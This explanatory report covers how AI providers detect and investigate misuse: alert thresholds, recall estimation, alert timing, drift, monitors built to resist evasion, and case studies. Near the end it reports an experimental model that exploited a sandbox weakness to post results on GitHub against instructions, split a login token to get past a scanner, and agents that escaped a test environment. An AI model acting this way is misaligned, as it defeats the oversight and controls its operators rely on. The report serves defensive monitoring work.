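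The provider should hire more reviewers only if the extra reviews prevent more harm than they cost. If a review costs *c* and catching a case prevents harm worth *H*, a review is worthwhile when the probability of misuse is more than *c*/*H*. If *c* is $10 and *H* is $10,000, the probability must be more than one in 1,000. Moving from the strict to the medium threshold catches ten more cases a day, which prevents $100,000 of harm for about $45,000 in reviews. Moving from medium to loose also catches ten more, but the reviews cost about $450,000. The provider should therefore hire enough people for the medium setting, about 126. The precision of all the alerts together can hide the fact that a looser threshold isn't worthwhile, because the alerts it adds are less likely to be misuse than the ones the provider already had.

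A provider can set different thresholds on the same score for different actions. If wrongly suspending an account costs the customer $5,000, and correctly suspending one prevents $10,000 of harm, the provider should suspend only when the probability of misuse is above one in three. The harm also differs between kinds of misuse, so a monitor for biological weapons should have a lower threshold than one for spam.

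These calculations depend on guesses about harm, and a high guess can determine the result. If the harm is $10 million, a $10 review is worthwhile even at the base rate of one in a million, so the provider would have to read every session. This is partly because the $10 covers the reviewer's time but not the intrusion on an innocent person whose conversation a stranger reads.

*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) favors looser thresholds. It describes a detector for malicious commands that use a computer's own legitimate tools. The researchers were surprised by how many false positives the detector produced, but they still preferred having analysts sift through more false alerts to risking a missed attack. That is right if a missed attack is far worse than an extra review and there are enough analysts. Otherwise, the extra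 alerts take time away from alerts more likely to be real attacks.

Many false alerts may also make the analysts less accurate. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searched for a target in images. When the share of images containing one fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets they missed rose from 7% to 30%. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport security staff are susceptible to this effect too. The effect may be larger or smaller for analysts reading suspicious conversations, which is a different task. But if they missed 30% of the real cases that reached them, the strict setting's recall would fall from 40% to 28%.

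### Why recall on live traffic is unknown

Of the figures in these examples, recall would be the hardest for a real provider to obtain. Precision is easy to measure, since reviewers can check a sample of alerts. The false positive rate is almost as easy, because nearly every session is harmless and the provider can simply divide false alerts by total sessions. To calculate recall, however, the provider needs the total number of real cases, including the ones nobody found.

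A provider can easily overestimate how much misuse its monitor catches. If the monitor catches 95% of known misuse, but most of that misuse is known because the monitor caught it, the figure is almost no evidence of how much misuse goes undetected.

Reading unflagged sessions at random is impractical when misuse is this rare. With 80% recall, the monitor misses ten cases among 50 million sessions, so staff would have to read about five million sessions to find one. Sampling works better just below the alert threshold. If 100,000 sessions a month fall slightly short of an alert, and staff read 2,000 of them at random and find three cases, the provider can estimate that the whole group contains about 150. With only three finds, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 440. This sample would also miss any misuse that the monitor scores as ordinary.

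### Planted test accounts

The provider can simulate some misuse itself, so that it knows how much there is to find. Testers open accounts and follow scripts that imitate misuse, such as the theft of an API key or a distillation campaign aimed at harmless material. The provider keeps a sealed list of these accounts and later counts how many the monitor flagged. If the reviewers don't know which accounts are tests, the exercise also measures the reviewers' performance.

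Small tests give imprecise results. If the monitor flags 16 of 20 planted accounts, its estimated recall is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. If it flags 80 of 100, the interval runs from about 71% to 87%. The provider should also report recall separately for each kind of misuse. A monitor that catches all 50 planted key thefts and 30 of 50 planted influence campaigns has 80% recall on the test, but its recall on live traffic depends on how common each kind is.

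Planted accounts can also be easier to catch than real ones. If the testers work from the same office and open their accounts on the same day, a monitor may flag the accounts from their metadata without detecting the misuse. Tests also often differ in style from real use, and Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 recognised most evaluations. A provider should give the planted accounts varied histories, compare them with confirmed real cases, and exclude the planted accounts from the baseline and the counts of real misuse. Even a well-designed test covers only the kinds of misuse its designers thought to imitate.

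Planting cases may not make reviewers more attentive, either. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases into a screening task did not improve detection over double screening, in which each image is checked twice. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an experiment in which bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find rare ones but also increased false alarms.

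### Comparing what two detectors find

Another method estimates the number of missed cases from the overlap between two detectors. Ecologists use it to estimate the size of animal populations. They mark and release the animals from one catch, then count how many marked animals appear in a second. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how many cases of a disease their records have missed.

Suppose one detector finds 60 confirmed cases of misuse in a month and another finds 50, with 30 cases on both lists. The second detector found half of the first detector's cases. If it also found half of all cases, its 50 must be half of the total, so the total is 100. In general:

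N = (number found by A × number found by B) / number found by both

The two detectors found 80 different cases between them, so an estimated 20 remain undiscovered. By that estimate, the first detector's recall is 60%, the second's is 50%, and their combined recall is 80%. Even if the method's assumptions hold, chance variation gives the total number of cases a 95% range of about 85 to 115.

*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* lists four assumptions, all of which are doubtful for AI misuse:

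- **The sources are independent.** Detectors that use the same embeddings, or that developers trained on the same confirmed cases, will tend to find the same misuse.
- **Investigators can match cases correctly.** One detector may flag an account and the other a cluster of sessions, and somebody has to recognise that both belong to one operation. If investigators recognise only 20 of the 30 matches, the estimated total rises to 150.
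- **Every case is equally easy to find.** Careless misuse is easier for both detectors than careful misuse.
- **The population does not change.** New operations start and old ones stop, so both detectors should examine records from the same period.

The third assumption can be badly wrong without any sign of it in the data. If the 100 cases were all fairly obvious, and there were another 300 that neither detector could recognise, the lists would still contain 60 and 50 cases with 30 in common. The estimate would still be 100, although the true total was 400.

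*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that dependence between two lists makes the estimate too low if a case on one list is more likely to be on the other, and too high if it is less likely. Two monitors that read the same prompts will probably produce an underestimate, so the provider should treat 100 as a likely minimum. A monitor of payment data and a monitor of prompts might produce an overestimate if they tend to catch different kinds of misuse.

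A third source, such as reports of misuse from victims, police or other companies, helps to check for dependence between the first two. Suppose these reports cover 40 cases, of which the first detector had found 24 and the second 20. If the detectors were independent, both should have found about 12 of the 40. If both found 18, they overlap more than expected, and the estimate of 100 is probably too low. But the check applies only to the sort of case that people report, and *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* cites a warning that neither independence nor equal chances of capture can be tested directly.

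Braeye, Verheagen and colleagues (2016), in *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology*, measured how much these failures matter. They simulated 5,000 cases of disease and three surveillance systems, then made the systems refer cases to each other and made some cases easier to find. Each of the five estimators was biased in at least one scenario. In the most complicated one, the better methods came within 20–30% of the true total. Braeye and colleagues still encourage using such methods in epidemiology where the links between sources are simple enough to model, though critics had called this an "act of faith". A provider may find its own detectors harder to model than hospitals, since the people it is counting are trying to avoid detection.

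### Whether an alert comes at the right time

A monitor can detect file theft but raise the alert too late to stop it. In October 2026, Pramod and colleagues at the University of Oxford published a benchmark of about 6,200 agent transcripts that tests the timing of alerts as well as their accuracy. They ran 17 monitor configurations on parts of the benchmark.

They define a "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when it carries out the attacker's overall goal. In one example, an agent drafts an email meant to trick people into revealing their passwords. At message 25 it commits to sending the email. It then collects the passwords, and at message 68 it sends stolen data to the attacker. A monitor gets credit if its first alert falls between those two messages, so an alert at message 1 is too early and one at message 71 is too late.

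Researchers usually summarize a monitor's accuracy with the AUC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. It equals the chance that a random harmful session scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. The table shows how four of the monitors performed on tasks that a user had split into innocent-looking requests, with the false positive rate limited to 10%.

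| What the monitor does | AUC | Recall | First alert within the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the agent's current message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| Reads the whole conversation and judges its overall intent | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| Reads the whole conversation and judges the agent's latest action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Picks out important passages and judges those | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

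The monitor with the highest AUC had the worst timing of the four. Nearly all the badly timed alerts came too early, often because the agent had taken a preparatory step that did no direct harm. Timing was much better for prompt injection, where the monitor that judged the latest action raised 95% of its first alerts within the window.

The timing measure is rather strict. The monitor that judged overall intent often raised its alert on the user's message just before the agent's first harmful act, and the measure did not count these alerts. When Pramod and colleagues allowed alerts up to four messages early, the share within the window rose by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors they checked. An early alert can also be useful for watching a session more closely, but it is a poor reason to block someone, and a reviewer who opens it may see nothing wrong and close the case. A provider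 should therefore keep monitoring the session even if the first reviewer dismisses the alert.

A high AUC doesn't guarantee a usable monitor when misuse is rare. A monitor that scores every harmful session above 96% of harmless sessions but below the other 4% has an AUC of 0.96. But it can't catch any misuse without also flagging 4% of harmless sessions, which is two million a day at the provider with 50 million. A provider needs to know the recall at a false positive rate it can handle, and the benchmark's 10% is about 10,000 times the rate the strict setting allows.

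How researchers choose a threshold also affects the results. Pramod and colleagues chose the best threshold for timing on the same transcripts they used for the final score, which makes that score optimistic. When they chose the threshold on separate transcripts, the share of well-timed alerts on split-up tasks fell by about 12 percentage points on average. A provider should likewise set its threshold on one month's traffic and measure the results on another month's.

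The benchmark's scores also depend on what counts as a false positive. In some transcripts, the agent refuses at the first step that would be harmful. Most versions of the monitors that judged actions still flagged 28–48% of these transcripts. These flags count as errors because the agent did nothing wrong, but a provider looking for people who repeatedly attempt misuse might want them. On the split-up tasks, language models rather than people labelled where harm began. When two models labelled the same 40 transcripts, they chose the same message 67.5% of the time, so the exact timing scores deserve some caution.

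### When use changes after the threshold is set

A threshold may stop being right within months because both normal use and misuse change, which statisticians call drift. The strict setting is especially sensitive to drift because it depends on the few harmless sessions with extreme scores. If the scores of harmless sessions follow a normal distribution, the strict threshold is about 4.3 standard deviations above the average. A rise of half a standard deviation in the average would increase false alerts from 500 a day to more than 4,000. An equal fall would reduce them to about 50, which might look like an improvement even if misuse scores had also fallen and more misuse was going undetected.

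The provider could keep the workload steady by flagging the 520 highest-scoring sessions each day, but the number of alerts would then stay the same even if misuse tripled. The provider can track both problems by recording the average score of ordinary traffic and running the same set of confirmed cases through the monitor every week.

Misuse can change quickly, so a detector trained on older examples can start to miss more of it. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and tested it on the rest. Over nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

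Weekly retraining largely solved this. Piet and colleagues added each week's new requests to the training data, using the detector's own verdicts as labels. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3% without any new human labels. Retraining worked because the jailbreaks changed gradually, so the detector could recognise most new ones by their resemblance to older ones. If the detector had labelled a completely new kind as harmless, retraining would have reinforced the mistake. The researchers simulated when some jailbreaks appeared, using their popularity on a website. They would have preferred to test on providers' live traffic, but privacy restrictions prevented this.

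### People who adapt to the monitor

Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector. Some do, and they can make recall fall faster than ordinary drift does. The problem is worst for guard models that anyone can download, because a person with a copy can learn where it fails without sending the provider any requests, so the provider has no warning and no failed attempts to learn from. Planted accounts and past cases will then overstate recall, because neither shows what such a person would do.

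One response is to keep part of the monitor secret. Anthropic, for example, withholds the number of clusters that Clio uses, but such a setting may leak or be guessed. Cryptographers prefer systems that stay secure even if everything except a key is public, because the owner can choose the key at random and replace it.

*Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to monitoring. The method uses a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The provider uses a secret key to generate a random direction in the space of these numbers, then trains the model further so that its activations point in that direction when its output breaks a rule and away from it otherwise. The monitor measures how closely each response's activations match the direction and raises an alert if the match is close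 enough. Somebody who knows the method but not the key can build a similar monitor, but its direction will be different, so testing an attack on it is a poor way to predict whether the attack will evade the provider's monitor.

In tests at a 1% false positive rate, people's best attacks against such copies would have evaded each of the older monitors at least 79% of the time. The secret key cut that rate by more than half. The results were less impressive for attacks that weren't designed to evade the monitor. The monitor with the key still missed between 34% and 68% of harmful responses, depending on the type of attack, but it did better than the alternatives on three of the four types.

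A 1% false positive rate would mean 500,000 false alerts a day for the provider with 50 million daily sessions, so this monitor's alerts could not yet go straight to reviewers. Its score could be one sign among several. Aremu and colleagues also assume that attackers never learn whether the monitor has flagged them. A provider that refuses a request or suspends an account as soon as an alert appears reveals some of that information, so it has to weigh the harm prevented by acting at once against the secrecy lost.

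## Investigating an alert and deciding what to do

When a score crosses the threshold, someone has to find out what happened and choose a response. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page about the team that investigates misuse of Claude, lists six stages: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. The table divides the work slightly differently and gives, for each step, the evidence needed and the easiest mistake to make.

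| Step | Evidence needed | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Automated triage | Scores, type of harm, other recent alerts on the account | Leaving an urgent case in the queue |
| Human review | The conversations, the account's history, the rule in question | Judging a fragment out of context |
| Search for linked accounts | Payment details, internet addresses, shared files or instructions | Assuming that people who share a service work together |
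| Attribution | Identity details, the operators' slips, outside reporting | Naming the wrong party |
| Action | Proof of a violation, an estimate of the harm | Punishing a victim or an innocent customer |
| Feedback | Confirmed verdicts, including false alarms | Training the monitor on wrong labels |

Outsiders know about these investigations mostly from the companies that carried them out. The companies chose which cases to publish, and they could not report misuse they missed. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report are the most notable and novel it had found and "aren't typical misuse."

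Some cases began without an alert. Anthropic started investigating a Russian-run propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, an outside research project. The operation had been using Claude to produce daily radio content, most of which looked like the work of an ordinary local journalist.

### Sorting the alerts

Software can merge alerts about the same account, remove duplicates and rank the rest. It can also act without waiting for a person. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an undated statement, describes rules and thresholds that trigger automated actions, and staff who audit the automated systems and decide edge cases.

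The ranking should account for how quickly an attack can progress as well as how severe it is. In one break-in that Anthropic investigated, the attackers went from one stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud environment in roughly three hours. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a case handled by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, in which an attacker used a coding chatbot to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of credentials in less than six hours.

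Suppose a provider's reviewers work eight hours a day and never have a backlog. If alerts arrive at random times, the average alert waits 5.3 hours, and 54% wait more than three hours. The provider can hire a night shift, or it can let software pause the most worrying sessions until somebody has read them. A pause usually harms an innocent customer much less than a ban, though a pause of a few hours would be serious for a hospital whose appointment system runs on the model.

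### Reading the conversations

A reviewer can read a conversation carefully and still miss the misuse. Anthropic found a Chinese app studio that used Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. In two weeks, over 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The standing instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. No single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it, so a reviewer who opened ten of these conversations might reasonably have closed the alert.

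More revealing evidence came from outside the chats. The studio had also used Claude to build the apps, and its developer documentation described a component that was active only while an app store was reviewing the app. So a reviewer needs to be able to look at the rest of the account's activity when a conversation is inconclusive. To limit the intrusion, the reviewer can start with the flagged conversation and look further only to answer a specific question.

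Reviewers can also see misuse that isn't there. Someone who opens a conversation already labelled "malware" may read ordinary system administration as an attack. To guard against this, a reviewer can write down the most plausible innocent explanation and then look for evidence that would distinguish it from misuse. For example, if the innocent explanation is that the user is a security tester working with permission, the targets should all belong to the same client, and the user should have no reason to hide the test from that client afterwards.

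### Finding the rest of the operation

Banning one account does little to stop an operator who has 15 others. Anthropic describes an Iranian operator who used free accounts in 16 single-person organizations to develop spyware and a phishing site aimed at people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the operator divided the work among later, smaller sessions. An investigator who looked only for refusals would have missed the more successful parts of the project.

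Investigators can find links through the operator's infrastructure. A French advertising agency used Claude to write for about 70 news sites that appeared to be independent. The agency hosted the sites on shared infrastructure behind a single deployment, so investigators could trace them to one account.

Some links between accounts are much weaker than others. If 500 customers use the same virtual private network (VPN), which hides their real internet addresses, and five of them belong to a criminal operation, banning everyone on that network would also ban 495 other people. The investigator should check how many innocent accounts share a feature before treating it as a link. An unusual file name that appears in only six accounts is better evidence than an address that appears in thousands.

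Even after correctly linking an account to an actor, investigators must decide what to do with it. Anthropic found nine accounts belonging to a group of probable freelancers in Russia who were building software for a swarm of armed drones. Eight of the accounts contained only ordinary freelance work. Anthropic defines disrupting a weapons operation as banning every account it could link to the actor, which suggests that it banned all nine. Banning them all is reasonable if the same people controlled every account, since they could have moved the drone project to another one. It would be harder to defend if one account belonged to a colleague who had nothing to do with the drones.

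### Working out who was responsible

A provider can ban an account without knowing who runs it, but it needs a better idea of who that is before it accuses a company or government. Anthropic warns that technical skill is no longer a reliable clue to who is behind an account, because AI lets one person do work that used to require a well-funded team.

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity that later turned out to be an espionage campaign. The attackers had manipulated Claude Code into trying to break into roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and a small number of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Outsiders largely have to take this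 attribution on trust, as they do with the distillation cases.

The September 2026 report describes a campaign against roughly 50 organizations. Anthropic doesn't say how it detected this campaign. The operators spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha. They took student data from an education company, reached a retailer's internal systems and retrieved citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. A lead agent divided the work among many others running in parallel. Saved files of targets and stolen credentials let each session continue from the last. A separate research program looked for unknown flaws in security products, and one of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

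Anthropic calls this an espionage operation, and some of the material the agents collected would interest a government. But Anthropic identified two of the operators as undergraduates, one of whom was applying for an offensive hacking job at a security company. It also reports that the group focused its hands-on break-ins on victims inside China, which is odd for a foreign intelligence operation. The evidence might fit either state contractors or talented students building a reputation. Anthropic does not claim that a government directed the group, and it didn't need to settle the question before banning the accounts.

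Investigators sometimes learn more from a criminal's server than from a provider's records. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November, describes a system named "exploit_agent". Google's analysts found it on an exposed test server, according to NTN24's Spanish-language news report *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*. The system compares popular web software before and after each security patch, works out what the patch fixed, writes code to exploit the flaw and runs it against sites that haven't updated. In September, Google had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system of this kind.

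The server also held stolen data and scripts for removing other attackers' backdoors. Google's data suggested that the targets were French media, entertainment and education websites. The configuration file included a comment in Russian with an instruction to enter the keys for the AI models "here, not in the chat" when setting up the system. The comment is evidence about its author, but it reads like advice to somebody else, so the operator may be a different person.

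Usage data alone might not have exposed exploit_agent. It sent requests to several models, some of which ran locally, where no provider keeps a record. Each outside provider would have seen only part of the work, and a request to explain what a patch has changed could also have come from a defender. Most such tools are still noisy. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that attackers are giving up stealth for speed and leaving recognizable traces, though Google expects them to become stealthier.

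### When the purpose stays unclear

In five biology cases from 2026, Anthropic learned much about what the users were doing but could not establish whether they meant harm. The same experiment may help design a vaccine or make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions, described the people as working scientists, and did not assert that they intended harm.

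One case began in May, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes severe pain and fever, in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade the immune system. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. The classifier had blocked every related exchange, but Anthropic investigated further because of the institute. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from regions where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform's developer was also building a way to reroute requests to a competitor's model when Claude refused them.

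A second researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals. Because classifiers on the stronger models blocked this subject, the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic believes gave mostly clerical help. The third case, the grant application written through a reseller's account, concerned viruses related to smallpox. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. The other two researchers were redesigning venoms and toxins, largely for medical purposes. Anthropic's classifiers mostly let this work through by design, since they are meant to stop novices from making known weapons.

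Anthropic banned the accounts in all five cases, but for at least the two toxin researchers, the stated reason was that they had used Claude from regions where Anthropic does not permit it. Banning users for their location is convenient because a provider can prove that someone hid their location much more easily than it can prove what they wanted a toxin for. But it would not help with identical research in a permitted country, and it does not distinguish harmless scientists from dangerous ones. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

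Anthropic concludes that providers should offer advanced biological abilities only to users whose identity and institution they have checked. These checks would give a reviewer evidence that the conversation can't provide, such as whether a laboratory has a safety committee. But they would put researchers at small or little-known institutions at a disadvantage, and they could miss a secret program at a respected institute. Anthropic itself cites the Soviet Union's Biopreparat, where most of the scientists believed their work was basic or defensive research.

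### Choosing a response

A warning suits a customer who may have misunderstood the rules, but a criminal who receives one learns what the provider has noticed. The provider can instead lower the account's usage limits or switch off a tool while it looks for more evidence. A permanent ban needs the strongest evidence because it may cut off a whole business and everyone who uses its product.

Bans often give only temporary protection. The operator of the biology platform regained access within days, and within weeks was using new consumer subscriptions under new identities. In another case, Anthropic banned a group in Yemen that was using Claude to write guidance software for rockets, but the group had already built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude. It had also test-fired a rocket, and when the test apparently failed, the group returned to Claude within hours to find out why.

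Acting early prevents more harm. Help Net Security reports that a China-linked group was using Google's Gemini model to design an automated hacking system, and that Google disabled the group's accounts and other assets while the group was still trying to build it. But if the provider bans an account early, it may know little about who the operators are or which other accounts they use. An investigator may therefore want to watch for a few more days, which is defensible if somebody is still drafting plans but not if an agent is already copying a victim's database.

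If the provider can identify the victims, it should usually tell them. It should avoid sounding too certain, because its records contain what an agent or attacker reported, which may be false. In the Anthropic report, for example, criminals who broke into an energy company claimed that they could control the charging of electric cars in customers' homes. A useful warning includes the time of the activity, the system involved and any stolen credentials, so that the victim's staff can check. When an attacker uses a stolen API key, the usage records point to the key's owner, so the provider should cancel the key and contact the owner rather than ban them.

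Other AI companies may have evidence that the investigator lacks. The dating-app studio used Claude for the conversations, another company's model to suggest replies for its paid human workers, and a third model to make pictures. Anthropic shared its findings with the companies involved and sent Apple and Google details of how the apps evaded review.

### When to tell the police

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to police. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI's systems had detected the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) says it was flagged for "furtherance of violent activities". OpenAI banned the account and considered telling the Royal Canadian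 Mounted Police (RCMP), but decided against it.

OpenAI's threshold for a referral, as quoted by The Republic, was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. The company said it had found no credible or imminent planning. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page from the law firm Edelson that is not a neutral account, repeats a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and that some wanted to contact the police.

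After the shooting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's procedures in a letter to Canada's AI minister. The criteria for referring an account to the police had become more flexible, because a user may be about to commit violence without having told ChatGPT the target, means and timing. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under the new criteria. Experts in mental health and behavior now help with difficult cases. O'Leary also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and regular checks of the automated systems' thresholds.

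The letter reveals two other weaknesses. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but it learned of the attacker's second account only after the police released the attacker's name. OpenAI had also begun to change the criteria before the shooting, since O'Leary dates that work to "several months ago", but she doesn't mention any review of accounts banned under the old ones. Such a review might have alerted the police to this account in time, though nobody can know whether they would have prevented the attack.

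A looser threshold means reporting more people who would never have hurt anyone. Suppose reviewers confirm violent content in 10,000 accounts a year, and ten of those users will go on to attack someone. If the provider requires a stated target, means and time, it might report two of the ten and 50 of the others. If it accepts vaguer signs, it might report seven of the ten and 500 of the others. It would then be reporting five more attackers and 450 more harmless people, or 90 for each additional attacker.

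Whether that is acceptable depends largely on what the police do. They may already know that the person owns guns or has threatened a neighbour, and a vague conversation could then help them recognise a real threat. This is the best argument for a lower threshold, because a provider sees only what the user types. But sending armed police to somebody in a mental-health crisis can cause harm, and people who expect to be reported may stop discussing violent thoughts with an AI model that might calm them down. A provider can reduce these harms by having trained specialists make the decision, sending only the relevant conversations, and telling the police what it doesn't know.

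A decision not to refer someone should also be easy to reopen. After banning the account in June 2025, OpenAI could no longer monitor activity on it, and the ban did nothing about any danger the person posed. The provider could schedule such cases for another review after a month, after any attempt to open a new account, and whenever the criteria change.

### When the agent is the unusual actor

An agent that breaks into a computer may be doing what its user asked, following a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, or exceeding its instructions to finish a harmless task. To tell these apart, an investigator needs the user's original request, the agent's permissions at the time, everything its tools returned and, if available, the model's written reasoning.

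OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an experimental model that employees were using internally. During an exercise in training a small language model quickly, they told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's workplace chat. The exercise's public instructions asked for submissions on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, then posted its results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it.

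In another session, a scanner detected a login token and blocked the model. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them when the program ran. It wrote, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was doing this to get past the scanner. A monitor that judged each action separately might have found them all acceptable.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can continue if it was a false alarm. When OpenAI replayed a small set of past incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. The missed actions included connecting to other machines without a good reason and trying to kill every process on a machine. OpenAI gives no catch rate,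 and a replayed model doesn't always repeat its original behavior.

Asking the user to decide makes sense when the main risk is to the user's own files. When the agent might harm an outsider, asking the user has the same weakness as letting customers review their own alerts. In the same month, OpenAI's experimental agents escaped a testing environment and accessed parts of Hugging Face's systems. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the incident in November, alleging that the company had inadequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. OpenAI rejected the allegations.

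If the fault is in the model, the provider should stop the session, cancel any credentials the agent has obtained and tell the people affected. Banning the user would not fix the fault. Instead of looking for linked accounts, the provider should then search other customers' sessions with the same model for similar behavior, since the model may have had the same opportunity there. If it finds many cases, it may have to withdraw the model until it fixes the fault. OpenAI also turned its incidents into new tests and reported that models with better results on these tests behaved more safely in use.

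### Wrongful bans and appeals

The people most at risk of a wrongful ban include customers whose keys were stolen, customers who share a network with criminals, security testers, and scientists who study dangerous organisms. Banned customers can lose their saved work, and the ban can interrupt service to their own customers. The provider should therefore tell banned customers which rule it thinks they broke and roughly when, and have someone who did not make the original decision review their reply.

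An AI provider can't always show the evidence to a user who appeals, because it may include other people's conversations or details that would help criminals avoid the monitor. The provider also can't accept every plausible explanation. Anthropic describes an attacker who broke into and extorted two companies, and who claimed to have also collected payments of $2,000 and $5,000 for legitimately reporting security flaws to them. Proof that someone works in security is relevant to an appeal, but it doesn't establish that the flagged activity was legitimate.

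The number of successful appeals is a poor measure of wrongful bans. Suppose a provider bans 10,000 accounts in a month and 200 of the bans are mistakes. If 30% of the innocent users appeal and half of those succeed, the provider reverses 30 bans, or 0.3% of the total. If 5% of the guilty users also appeal, all without success, about 5.5% of appeals succeed. Neither percentage is close to the real error rate of 2%. A low reversal rate could mean that the bans were accurate, that few people knew how to appeal, or that the staff reviewing appeals nearly always upheld their colleagues' decisions.

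A better method is to have a second reviewer, who doesn't know the first one's reasoning, check a random sample of bans. If the reviewer checks 500 bans and finds ten mistakes, the estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 3.6%. The provider should report the rate separately for automated bans and for those a person approved. This method still misses errors that both reviewers would make, such as blaming the owner of a stolen key for the attack.

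### Using the result to improve the monitor

After each case, the provider can turn what it learned into new signatures, training examples or rules. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and used the results to update its classifiers for detecting the most dangerous actors. After the case in the Central African Republic, it built automated detectors for similar behavior. Google uses its findings about Gemini misuse in the same way, according to *Google威脅情報報告*, a Hong Kong news report from am730.

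But a ban isn't a reliable label for training. If a developer marked all nine of the drone group's accounts as misuse, the monitor would learn from eight of them that ordinary freelance programming is suspicious. It would likewise learn to flag medical research from the toxin researchers' conversations, even though the stated violation was where the researchers lived. The provider should record the reason for each ban and mark which conversations broke a rule.

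Dismissed alerts need similar care, because a hurried reviewer may have closed a real case, and retraining on it would reinforce the mistake. Before using dismissed alerts for training, the provider can have a second person reread a random sample of them. It can also keep unresolved cases, such as the biology ones, out of the training data.

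## Giving outsiders access to usage data

Developing and testing monitors requires data from real users, which most people outside the companies that hold it can't access. A provider can test a new detector on last month's traffic, but a university researcher has to use public or simulated conversations, which won't show how many false alarms the detector would raise in real use.

Public collections of usage data are much smaller than the records companies hold. *AgentLogs* (2026), which presents a dataset of coding agents' work on GitHub, describes earlier collections of the same kind. Microsoft researchers studied 13.5 million conversations from a deployed system but published only aggregate results. SWE-chat, which is public, has nearly 18,000 conversations, all from developers who had installed a particular logging tool. If one conversation in a million involved some kind of misuse, Microsoft's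 records would contain about 13 cases, while SWE-chat would have a 2% chance of containing even one.

### Who holds the records

No single company has all the usage data. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) describes how this data is spread along a supply chain. For example, Mistral developed the model Mistral Large, but Microsoft hosts it on its Azure servers. When someone practises a language with Duolingo Max, which uses GPT-4, both Duolingo and the company hosting the model receive the conversation.

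| Party | What it usually has | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer that hosts its own model | Requests from all its direct customers | The identity of a customer's users |
| Cloud company hosting someone else's model | Requests sent through its platform | Requests sent to the developer or to other hosts |
| Application builder | Its users' accounts and conversations | Activity in other applications |
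| Business customer | Employees' identities and the purpose of their work | Use of AI through employees' personal accounts |
| Person running a downloaded model | Everything, if they choose to keep it | Nothing about their own use |

Suppose a chatbot for pharmacists receives 50 questions about lethal doses. The company hosting the model can see the questions, the company that built the chatbot knows that one user sent them all, and the pharmacy chain knows that this user stopped working there in March. Each might reasonably ignore the information it has on its own.

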